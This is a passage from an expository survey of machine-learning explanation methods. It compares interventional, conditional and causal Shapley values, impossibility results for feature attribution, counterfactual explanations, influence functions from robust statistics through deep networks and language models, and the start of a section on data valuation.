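Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland had set out to make the improvement that Janzing's team warned against. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), they kept Lundberg and Lee's definition and estimated the conditional payoff directly. One of their methods assumes that the features follow a multivariate bell curve, and another gives more weight to training examples that resemble the applicant on the known features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) sorts the techniques into six classes and describes the independence assumption as biased when features are dependent. This bias is in estimating the conditional value, so it matters only to someone who wants that value.

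A stronger reason to avoid the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that could never occur. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show a handwritten digit with some of its pixels replaced by pixels from other images, and the result doesn't look like any digit. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that happens to label pictures with many black pixels as dogs. If the baseline is black, this quirk could strongly affect the explanation of a real photograph of a dog.

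Frye's team tested how often the problem produces wrong explanations. They generated data with 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden number, which was 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly, so a good explanation should give the five largest scores to those five features. Interventional values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers with very little noise and two-thirds with the most. Conditional values failed far less often. The interventional method mixes values from different cases, which breaks the correlations between features, so many of the mixed inputs were outliers themselves.

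They also trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on the column for sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. Its average interventional score for sex across the dataset fell to zero, while the conditional scores for the two networks were similar. An auditor who used interventional scores would have concluded that the adjustment had worked, although the predictions had barely changed.

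Janzing's team and Frye's team are arguing about the same mathematical fact, that a conditional value gives credit to a column the model doesn't read if its contents can be inferred from other columns. This looks like an error when the column is a duplicate of the debt record, and like a useful warning when it is the applicant's sex. But the warning can be false. In Datta, Sen and Zick's example, the moving company's system used the ability to lift heavy weights and ignored gender. Conditional values would still give gender some of the credit, because it is correlated with lifting ability.

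### True to the model or true to the data?

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on what somebody wants to explain. It calls interventional values "true to the model" because they credit only the features the model uses, and conditional values "true to the data" because they reflect the correlations among features. SHAP's creators, Lundberg and Lee, coauthored the paper, which writes the interventional payoff with Pearl's do-operator, so they were using causal notation by 2020.

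For the first case, Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from LendingClub, a lending site, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is unsurprising because the model was linear in the log odds, so its interventional values equal the changes this procedure produces.

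The other case was finding genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen's team took real gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. They also give credit to genes that are merely correlated with a cause, so the ranking is a list of candidates to test in the laboratory. The team note that biologists more often use the elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so the choice of Shapley value matters less.

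Awkwardly, conditional values depend on which features we choose to explain. Chen's team predicted deaths within five years among 25,535 people from their age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the list of features to explain, it received credit and the other features' scores shrank. Similarly, the first debt column scores 1/2 if we leave its copy off the list and 1/4 if we include it.

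*Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) objects that causal arguments for the interventional payoff rest on assumptions that are hard to check, such as the absence of unmeasured confounders. This doesn't refute Janzing's argument, which is only about the model's inputs and needs no such assumption. The paper's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that interventional values depend on the model's outputs where there are no data to show whether those outputs are sensible.

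*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise in which we intervene on the features but average only over inputs that resemble real data. This doesn't help with the two debt columns, because the only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Setting x₂ to 1 leaves only cases in which x₁ is also 1, so each column gets 1/4 again. To find out which column the model uses, we have to give it an applicant whose two columns differ.

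### Adding a causal graph of the world

Losing a job can make somebody miss a payment. Interventional SHAP values exclude this effect by design, and conditional values don't distinguish it from the reverse, in which missing payments makes people lose their jobs. Several researchers have therefore added knowledge of real-world causes to the calculation.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional payoff but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom and keeps the others. The method works with partial knowledge of the causal order, because features whose order is unknown can still join in any order. On the census data, they put age, sex, native country and race before all other features. Sex scored fairly low in the ordinary conditional version but highest of all features in the asymmetric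 one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and hours worked.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps all the orders and changes the payoff to E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. This looks like the formula that Janzing's team used, but the intervention happens in the world, so the features outside S respond to it. Suppose the season affects the temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone. Interventional values give the same explanation for a 13°C day in winter and a 13°C day in fall. Causal values give different explanations because 13°C is warm for winter and cool for fall.

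We can compare the four versions on the 1,000 borrowers from earlier, among whom job loss raised the chance of missing a payment. A model that has learned their default rates computes f = 0.1 + 0.2·X + 0.5·Z, where X is a missed payment and Z is a lost job. For a borrower with both, the model predicts 0.8, which is 0.35 above the average prediction of 0.45. Each version divides this 0.35 between X and Z.

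| Version | Missed payment | Lost job |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | 0.145 | 0.205 |
| Asymmetric (job loss first) | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Causal | 0.07 | 0.28 |

Each row answers a different question about the prediction:

- Interventional: how much does it change when somebody enters this value on the form and leaves the other boxes alone?
- Conditional: how much does our best guess of it change when we learn this value? This question is about information and not about causes.
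- Asymmetric: how much does our best guess change if we learn about causes before we learn about their effects?
- Causal: how much would it change if somebody altered this feature of the borrower's life and her other features responded?

All but the asymmetric version average the answer over every order in which the features could join.

In the causal row, setting job loss first raises the share of people who miss a payment from 0.5 to 0.8, which adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the prediction. This indirect effect is absent when we set the missed payment first, so on average job loss gets 0.03 more than its interventional score. Heskes and colleagues can report the direct and indirect parts of the score separately, which for job loss are 0.25 and 0.03. Shapley Flow, which Lundberg published with Jiaxuan Wang and Jenna Wiens in 2020, scores the arrows of the causal graph instead of the features.

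Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that the conditional version is unsound because it treats correlation as causation. The conditional row averages two asymmetric results, (0.04, 0.31) with job loss first and (0.25, 0.10) with the missed payment first, which contradict each other if we read them as causal accounts. This is a good reason not to read conditional values causally, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which features are informative. Rozenfeld also describes Heskes's method as a reweighting of orders, but it changes the payoff.

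Asymmetric Shapley values can change when we add a causal arrow between two features, even if the arrow has zero effect. Heskes's team consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. If we add an arrow from the first feature to the second but keep its effect at zero, their asymmetric values are 0 and 1/2, respectively.

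Software for both methods now exists. The package described in *shapr* (2025) requires the user to specify at least a partial causal ordering and, for causal values, whether each group of features is subject to confounding. The data usually can't show whether these specifications are right. People also dispute whether some features, such as sex, can have causal effects at all. An interventional value for sex only requires changing the model's input, but a causal Shapley value requires do(sex) in the world, and Holland would say that no such treatment exists.

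### An effect on the prediction or an effect on default?

A missed payment raised the borrowers' real risk of default by 0.2, but 0.2 does not appear in the table. One reason is that the scores are measured against the average over all borrowers. Half of them missed a payment, so the effect of missing one, relative to that average, is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The interventional score matches this only because the model had learned the true default rates and had a column for the one confounder.

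The bank's earlier model, f = 0.2 + 0.5x, had no job column. With only one feature, all four versions give the missed payment a score of 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25 instead of 0.10. Even the causal version can't correct this, because its causal graph describes how features affect each other, but the output it explains is still the model's prediction.

Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high. In 2021, for example, Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study which eligibility rules for cancer trials could be relaxed. They took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how a treatment affects survival. But a rule's Shapley value can also be zero because its effects cancel out. Suppose a rule raises some result from 0 to 1 when it is the only rule, and lowers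 it from 2 to 1 when a second rule is already in place. Its Shapley value is zero, although dropping it from the pair would change the result from 1 to 2.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues criticize Liu's interpretation in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in a journal in 2024) and prove a general result about such mistakes. They ask what we can learn from an attribution about how the model would respond to a moderate change in one feature, such as whether raising it would increase or reduce the output.

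The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP both qualify. Conditional SHAP doesn't, because it gives the unused debt column a score of 1/4 even though that column's function is zero.

The first assumption is that the feature varies continuously around the input and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes we care about. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to include any behavior inside that range, combined with whatever behavior is needed outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

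A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a model scores applicants on a single feature x, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B is 3x up to x = 1/2 and 2 − x after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in x would raise the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features. Conditional SHAP, which the theorem doesn't cover, also fails on this example.

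Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for a test that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behavior, such as rising and falling. The test's chance of being right when the output rises and its chance of being right when the output falls, each for the worst possible model, add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

This result concerns worst cases, so it leaves open whether SHAP works on the models people actually train. Bilodeau's team also prove that, for a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the attributions against what happened when they moved a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients,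 SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but none of the methods did well on images.

The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it suggests. It leaves the following possible:

- If the model is linear, most attribution methods reveal its behavior correctly.
- If the change is small enough, the gradient gives the right answer.
- For larger changes, we can run the model on the altered inputs and look.

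The last of these can require many runs of the model. Bilodeau's team estimate that, if the model's output can't change too steeply, a test with about 20,000 runs would detect a real response to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time and never give a false positive. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

### Counterfactual explanations

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a more direct answer for rejected applicants. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. One of their examples tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that she would have received the loan with £45,000. To find such a change, they search for the input x′ that minimizes

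λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the output the applicant wants and d is the distance from her actual input. They increase λ until the output is close enough to y′. The distance they recommend adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies.

The counterfactual explanation for our original loan applicant is that she would have been approved without the missed payment, which her SHAP scores didn't show.

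Counterfactuals and Shapley values coincide in one special case. Suppose the nearest counterfactual changes k features, and we use it as the baseline to explain the decision itself, with 1 for rejection and 0 for approval. No smaller set of those changes would get the applicant approved, because that set would be a nearer counterfactual. So the applicant is rejected again if any one of the k features returns to its original value. If we restore the features one at a time, the first gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives each feature 1/k. These equal shares leave out how far each feature has to move, which is the useful part of a counterfactual. In 2023 Emanuele Albini and colleagues proved a more general equivalence, but it holds only under certain conditions and after modifying both methods.

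According to Bilodeau's paper, Hidde Fokkema and colleagues proved in 2022 that attribution methods whose scores vary smoothly with the input, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can mislead users about how to change an input near a model's decision boundary. This happens because the right direction to move can switch abruptly there, while the scores can only change gradually.

Wachter's method, like interventional SHAP, changes the answers on the form without changing the person's circumstances. Heskes and colleagues complain that counterfactual methods ignore how a change in one feature may cause a change in another. For the borrower with a lost job and a missed payment, changing only the job box lowers the predicted risk from 0.8 to 0.3. If she actually found work, she might also stop missing payments, and the prediction could fall as low as 0.1. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues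 argued in 2020 that advising applicants what to do therefore requires a causal model of their circumstances as well as access to the lender's model.

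## How did influence functions pass from robust statistics to machine learning?

While the methods in the last few sections score the parts of one input, an influence function scores a data point by how fast an estimate changes as that point's weight changes. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to measure how much one wrong observation could distort an estimate. In 2017 Koh and Liang used the same derivative to ask which training examples are responsible for a neural network's prediction.

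### How far can one bad observation move an estimate?

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. If somebody types 1,000 instead of 10, the mean rises to 251.5, but the median is 2.5 either way. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that bad data can't move very far, such as the median.

In 1974 Frank Hampel made this contrast precise. Let P be the distribution of the data and T(P) the estimate we calculate from it. Now mix in a small weight ε of a single point z:

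P_ε = (1 − ε)·P + ε·δ_z,

where δ_z is the distribution that puts all its weight on z. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate starts to move:

IF(z) = dT(P_ε)/dε at ε = 0.

For the mean of our four numbers, T(P_ε) = (1 − ε)·4 + ε·z, so IF(z) = z − 4. The influence of 10 is 6, and the size of the influence grows without bound as z moves away from 4. The median's influence function levels off instead.

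Richard von Mises had already treated estimates as functions of a whole distribution in 1947, and expanded them in the way that a Taylor series expands an ordinary function. Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Discriminative Jackknife*, write the expansion for a model's parameters as

θ̂_ε = θ̂ + ε·I₁ + (ε²/2)·I₂ + …,

where I₁ is the influence function and the later terms correct it.

Louis Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife of 1972 uses the same derivative to estimate how uncertain a result is. The ordinary jackknife does this by deleting each observation in turn and recalculating. Jaeckel instead reduced each observation's weight very slightly. Our four numbers have influences of −3, −2, −1 and 6, so his method estimates the standard error of their mean as √(9 + 4 + 1 + 36)/4, or about 1.77.

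In 1977, R. Dennis Cook measured how much a regression's predictions change when we delete an observation entirely. Cook's distance adds up the squared changes in all the predictions, then divides by the number of coefficients times the estimated variance of the errors. The mean is a regression with one coefficient and no features. Deleting 10 changes all four predictions by 2, so its distance is (4 × 2²)/(50/3) = 0.96. The distance for 1 is 0.24.

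### Removing 10

Removing 10 lowers the mean from 4 to 2, a change of −2. To estimate this change with the influence function, we treat removal as a change in weight. Each of the four numbers has a weight of 1/4, so removing 10 changes its weight by −1/4. The first-order estimate is therefore 6 × (−1/4) = −1.5, which is three quarters of the actual change.

The mean isn't a straight-line function of this weight. If we change the weight of 10 by ε and leave the other weights alone, the mean is

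θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε).

The slope is 6 at ε = 0 but steepens to about 10.7 at ε = −1/4, because the total weight shrinks as we take weight away, so the remaining numbers count for more. The influence function uses the starting slope all the way from ε = 0 to ε = −1/4. Adding the next terms of the expansion gives −1.5 − 0.375 − 0.094 and so on, which converges to −2.

For a mean of n numbers, the true change is always n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so it is a third larger than the estimate with four numbers and about 0.1% larger with a thousand.

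### The formula for a trained model

A trained model's parameters are also an estimate calculated from data, so they have an influence function too. Koh and Liang derive it for parameters θ̂ that minimize the average training loss R(θ). They add a little extra weight ε to one training example z, so that the new parameters θ̂_ε minimize R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ), and then proceed as follows:

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ̂_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ̂_ε) = 0.
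2. Let Δ = θ̂_ε − θ̂ be the change in the parameters. Near θ̂, the gradient of R is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R.
3. ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was already a minimum. We can also ignore terms that multiply ε by Δ, since both are tiny. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0.
4. Solving for the change gives Δ ≈ −ε·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

To find the effect on the loss for a test example, we multiply this change by the gradient of the test loss. The influence of z on the test loss is

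I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that a positive score means giving z more weight would raise the test loss, so z is harmful for this prediction. A negative score means z is helpful. We predict the effect of removing z by multiplying the score by −1/n.

For the mean, we can use the loss ½(z − θ)². The gradient for 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so step 4 gives 6ε, and setting ε = −1/4 gives −1.5 again. The step from parameters to test loss adds another error. If the test point is 3, the formula predicts that removing 10 will lower the loss by 1.5, but the loss doesn't change, because the mean moves from 4 to 2 and both are the same distance from 3. Such a large move is unlikely when there are thousands of examples.

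The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the resistance of the other training examples. If those examples vary little in some direction, moving the parameters that way barely raises their loss, so one example can have a large effect. In a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving out H⁻¹ makes every training 7 look helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 look harmful, because pixel values are never negative. With H⁻¹ included, many of the harmful images are 7s.

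### How to avoid writing down the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries, and inverting it would take on the order of 10¹⁸ steps. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix because they need only the vector s = H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂). Each training example's score, −s·∇L(z, θ̂), then takes one gradient and one dot product.

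They find s using Hessian–vector products. Multiplying the Hessian H by a vector v gives the rate at which the gradient changes as we move the parameters in the direction v. We could approximate this product by calculating the gradient at two nearby points and subtracting. In 1994, Barak Pearlmutter showed how to calculate it exactly with about as much computation as a gradient takes.

We then look for the s that satisfies Hs = v, with v now the test gradient. One way is to minimize ½sᵀHs − vᵀs by conjugate gradients, a standard search method that uses H only to multiply vectors. Another, which Naman Agarwal and colleagues developed and called LiSSA, starts with s = v and keeps applying the rule

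new s = v + (I − H)·(old s).

If H were the single number 0.5 and v were 1, H⁻¹v would be 2, and the rule would approach it through 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. The rule requires scaling the loss so that H isn't too large. Each step can use the Hessian of one randomly chosen example instead of going through the whole dataset.

### Did the predictions match retraining?

Earlier statisticians worked with small datasets. Koh and Liang cite, for example, a 1980 paper by Cook and Sanford Weisberg with 24 observations and 10 variables. Koh and Liang used 55,000 handwritten digits and a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters. They took a test digit the model had misclassified, found the 500 training images with the most influence on it, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. LiSSA was also accurate when they averaged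 ten runs of 5,000 steps each.

They then tried a small neural network with 2,616 parameters. Its training had not converged, and its loss curved downwards in some directions, so the Hessian did not meet the formula's assumptions. They made the Hessian invertible by adding a constant to its diagonal, which is called damping. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. The result is impressive, but the network was tiny, and they retrained it for 30,000 steps from its existing parameters instead of from scratch.

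They also tested a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative doesn't exist. The influence estimates were far too large. When they smoothed the corner slightly for the influence calculation only, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

### Finding the examples that cause errors

Koh and Liang simulated a problem that arises when a model is used on patients unlike those in its training data. Using data on about 20,000 diabetic patients, they trained a model to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. Three of the 24 children in the training data had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, leaving four children, three of them readmitted. A model trained on the remaining data misclassified many children in the test data.

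The model's coefficients didn't make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when influences were calculated for the prediction on one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had been readmitted were harmful to the prediction, and the other was helpful.

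In another experiment, they looked for mislabeled emails. They flipped the "spam" or "not spam" label on a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, then simulated a person checking the emails one by one and correcting any wrong labels. They ranked the emails by each one's influence on its own loss, I(z, z), which approximates how wrong the model would be about that email if it had never seen it. Over 40 repetitions, checking in this order found the flipped labels sooner than checking the emails with the highest loss first, and much sooner than checking at random.

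This result is useful but a weak test of the formula, because the formula can rank mislabeled examples near the top even if its predictions about retraining are very inaccurate.

### Fragile in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether Koh and Liang's success with a small network would extend to larger ones. They began by using measurements of iris flowers to train networks small enough that they could calculate the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.51 without it. Widening a layer from 8 neurons to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making the network deeper also lowered it.

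For image networks, they chose two test images, one with the highest loss and one with a typical loss, then compared the estimates with the results of retraining for the 40 most influential training images. The table shows the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from the smallest to the deepest.

| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, typical loss | CIFAR-10 photographs, highest loss |
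|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Each number comes from a single test image, so small differences mean little, but the decline with depth is clear. Even in the small network, the estimates were much worse for training images with unremarkable influence scores than for those with the top scores.

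On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted that retraining could give a true answer here. When they trained the network for two more passes through the data without removing any photographs, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. Removing one photograph could easily change the loss by less than that.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still considered the cause unclear and reexamined the procedures for validating influence functions.

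### What does the formula estimate in a neural network?

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between the influence estimate and retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining usually starts from scratch, while the formula describes small moves from the trained parameters. A neural network's loss has many low points, so the two can end up in different places.
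2. Damping acts as a penalty on moving far from the trained parameters, and retraining has no such penalty.
3. Training usually stops before it converges. Retraining then changes the parameters partly because it trains for longer, which has nothing to do with the missing example.
4. The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves, as with the mean of four numbers.
5. LiSSA and similar methods find H⁻¹v only approximately.

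The first three accounted for most of the difference in every task tested. The fourth and fifth, which are errors in the ordinary sense, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

They then defined a quantity that the formula does estimate well, called the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. If training stopped at parameters θˢ, the PBRF for removing z is the θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/N)·L(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θˢ‖².

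D measures how far the new prediction for training example i is from the old one. For a squared-error loss, it is proportional to the square of the difference. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, and the third is the damping penalty. The PBRF describes what happens if we make the model forget z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were.

Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of each of several networks for handwritten digits. The table shows how well the influence estimates correlated with the results.

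| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They conclude that influence functions aren't fragile, but accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed. The numbers in the last column are very high, though we should expect some agreement because the PBRF has the same damping and starting point as the formula. For LeNet, the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52.

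Whether influence functions are still useful given this result depends on the question. For finding mislabeled examples, the PBRF is probably as good as retraining, and it leaves out the effects of longer training that confounded the ImageNet experiment. But a photographer who asks whether a model would have behaved differently if it hadn't been trained on her pictures is asking about training from scratch, and the first two columns suggest that she can't get the answer from the formula.

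### Large language models

Language models made the calculation much larger. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, an approximation that needs less computation because it treats each layer separately and uses the structure of the gradients.

For a single training example, the gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the signals entering the layer and the slopes coming back from its output. K-FAC, the method that EK-FAC improves on, assumes these signals and slopes vary independently. It can then replace the layer's part of the Hessian with two small matrices, one for the signals and one for the slopes. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have a trillion entries, while the two small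 matrices have a million entries each. EK-FAC keeps the directions defined by these matrices but measures the curvature along each one from the data.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse's team applied this to four language models, the smallest with 810 million parameters. They checked their estimates against the PBRF rather than retraining. The checks can therefore show that the estimates approximate the PBRF well, but not that a model trained without a given text would have answered differently.

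They also cautioned that the models they studied had only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The scores therefore concern how a response came to be in a model's "initial repertoire", and can't explain why a finished assistant gave one response instead of another. The responses they studied also came from an assistant built on a larger model. Since influence patterns varied a good deal with model size, they weren't sure how far their conclusions applied to that larger model.

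### Correcting the underestimate

The influence function estimated the effect of removing 10 as −1.5, when the actual effect was −2. Influence functions also underestimate effects in logistic regression when each example has many features. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects most of this error with little computation.

They start from a more accurate method, the Newton step, which recalculates the Hessian without the removed examples before applying the formula. It gives the exact answer whenever the loss is quadratic in the parameters, as it is for the mean. But every new set of removed examples requires a new inverse Hessian.

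A rescaled influence function takes the Newton step for each example separately and adds up the results. For linear and logistic regression, this only requires dividing each influence estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, the share it contributes to the curvature in its own direction. Each of our four numbers has a leverage of 1/4, so an influence estimate of −1.5 becomes −1.5/(3/4) = −2.

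| Removed | Influence function | Rescaled | Newton step | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 and 10 | −1.25 | −1.67 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

In the second row, removing two numbers takes away half the total weight, so we should divide by 1/2, but the rescaled method accounts for only one missing number at a time. The error is small when we remove a few examples from thousands.

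Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on logistic regressions for five datasets of images, emails and sounds. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitted the model each time. The ordinary estimates were usually too small, while the rescaled ones were close to the true effects and to the Newton step. On one dataset, which had 1,800 images of dogs and fish and 2,048 features, the ordinary estimates became accurate only with a strong penalty on large parameters. The ordinary and rescaled estimates agreed when there were many more examples than features.

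A second paper explains how the errors grow. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, study logistic regression with n examples and d features that follow a bell curve, where both d and the number of removed examples k are much smaller than √n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that for a random set of removed examples

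- the Newton step's average error is about kd/n²;
- the average gap between the Newton step and the influence function is about (k^1.5·d^0.5 + k^0.5·d^1.5)/n².

When the number of features, d, is much larger than the number of removed examples, k, the gap between the influence function's estimate and the Newton step's is about √(d/k) times the Newton step's error. With 400 features and four removed examples, the influence function would be roughly ten times less accurate than the Newton step. Earlier guarantees required the loss to be strongly convex everywhere, but the new general theorem requires this only near the Newton step.

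Neither paper settles the argument about deep networks. Both the experiments and the error rates concern losses with a single lowest point. Rescaling also corrects the fourth item on Bae and colleagues' list, which was one of the small ones. The large ones come from where retraining starts and stops, and a better formula for small moves can't remove them. (Some newer methods avoid the inverse Hessian or learn from many retrained models.)

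### The branch that estimates causal effects

Influence functions are connected to causal inference through their use as a proof technique in mathematical statistics. Rubinstein and Hopkins distinguish this use, which has a long history, from the use of influence functions as an algorithm for data attribution. Part of that history concerns semiparametric models, which specify the quantity we care about and leave the rest of the distribution free. In the 1990s, James Robins, Jinyong Hahn and others worked out what the theory of these models implies for average treatment effects.

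Take the 1,000 borrowers again, where X is a missed payment, Z is a lost job and Y is default. We want τ, the average effect of a missed payment on default, which is 0.2. Let m₁(Z) and m₀(Z) be the expected default rates with and without a missed payment, and let e(Z) be the probability of missing one. The influence of one borrower on τ is

m₁(Z) − m₀(Z) + X·(Y − m₁(Z))/e(Z) − (1 − X)·(Y − m₀(Z))/(1 − e(Z)) − τ.

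Statisticians call this the efficient influence function. Its variance divided by n is the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator of τ can have in large samples, unless we make further assumptions.

It also corrects mistakes. Suppose an analyst uses the bank's crude model, which leaves out job loss and predicts default rates of 0.7 with a missed payment and 0.2 without. The first two terms then give the confounded effect of 0.5. If the analyst knows that 80% of those who lost their jobs missed a payment and 20% of the others did, the third term averages −0.15 over all borrowers and the fourth subtracts another 0.15. The estimate becomes 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.2, the correct effect. The correction works if either the default model or the model of who misses payments is right, provided there is no unmeasured confounder.

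Using the true default rates in this formula, a borrower who kept her job, missed a payment and defaulted has an influence of 3.5, while one who lost her job, missed a payment and defaulted has an influence of 0.25. The first counts for more because few borrowers with jobs miss payments, so she has to represent many others. A borrower's influence is therefore not the effect of a missed payment on her.

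This formula and Koh and Liang's are both derivatives with respect to the weight of one data point, and both go back to von Mises and Hampel. But Koh and Liang took theirs from a 1982 book on regression by Cook and Weisberg, not from the study of treatment effects. Their conference paper cites no work on estimating treatment effects. The closest reference is a 1998 textbook by Aad van der Vaart, which they cite for a more rigorous derivation and which covers semiparametric models among many other topics. The conference paper doesn't cite Hampel either. In a later revision, Koh and Liang name Hampel and Jaeckel as the founders of the method and thank readers for pointing out omissions.

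The two branches met in 2020, when Alaa and van der Schaar wanted to know how uncertain a neural network's predictions were without retraining it for every example. They used the expansion in higher-order influence functions from a 2008 paper by Robins and colleagues to add a second term to Koh and Liang's formula.

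## How is credit assigned to training data without influence functions?

The photographer in the previous section wanted to know how a model would have behaved without her pictures. The most direct way to find out is to train one without them. The methods in this section either retrain many times or look for a substitute that needs less computation. They borrow ideas from game theory, calculus, surrogate models and Bayesian statistics.

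### One dataset, many possible models

Let f(S) be a model's output for some chosen input after training on the dataset S. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order, so f(S) varies from run to run. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, therefore define the effect of removing a set of examples R as an average over these random choices:

E[f(S) − f(S \ R)],

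where S \ R is the dataset without R. They call this a data counterfactual.

In Holland's terms, it is an average causal effect. We can't send a fourth grader through the same year twice, but we can train one model with R and another without it. However, each outcome requires a training run, and the results of one run with R and one without may differ only by chance. Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same data to estimate one average output. For a large language model, even one extra run is usually too expensive.

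### Training examples as players

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, wanted a fair way to value the data that people contribute, such as medical records. They treat each record as a player in a cooperative game. If V(S) is the model's performance after training on S, the Data Shapley value of record i is

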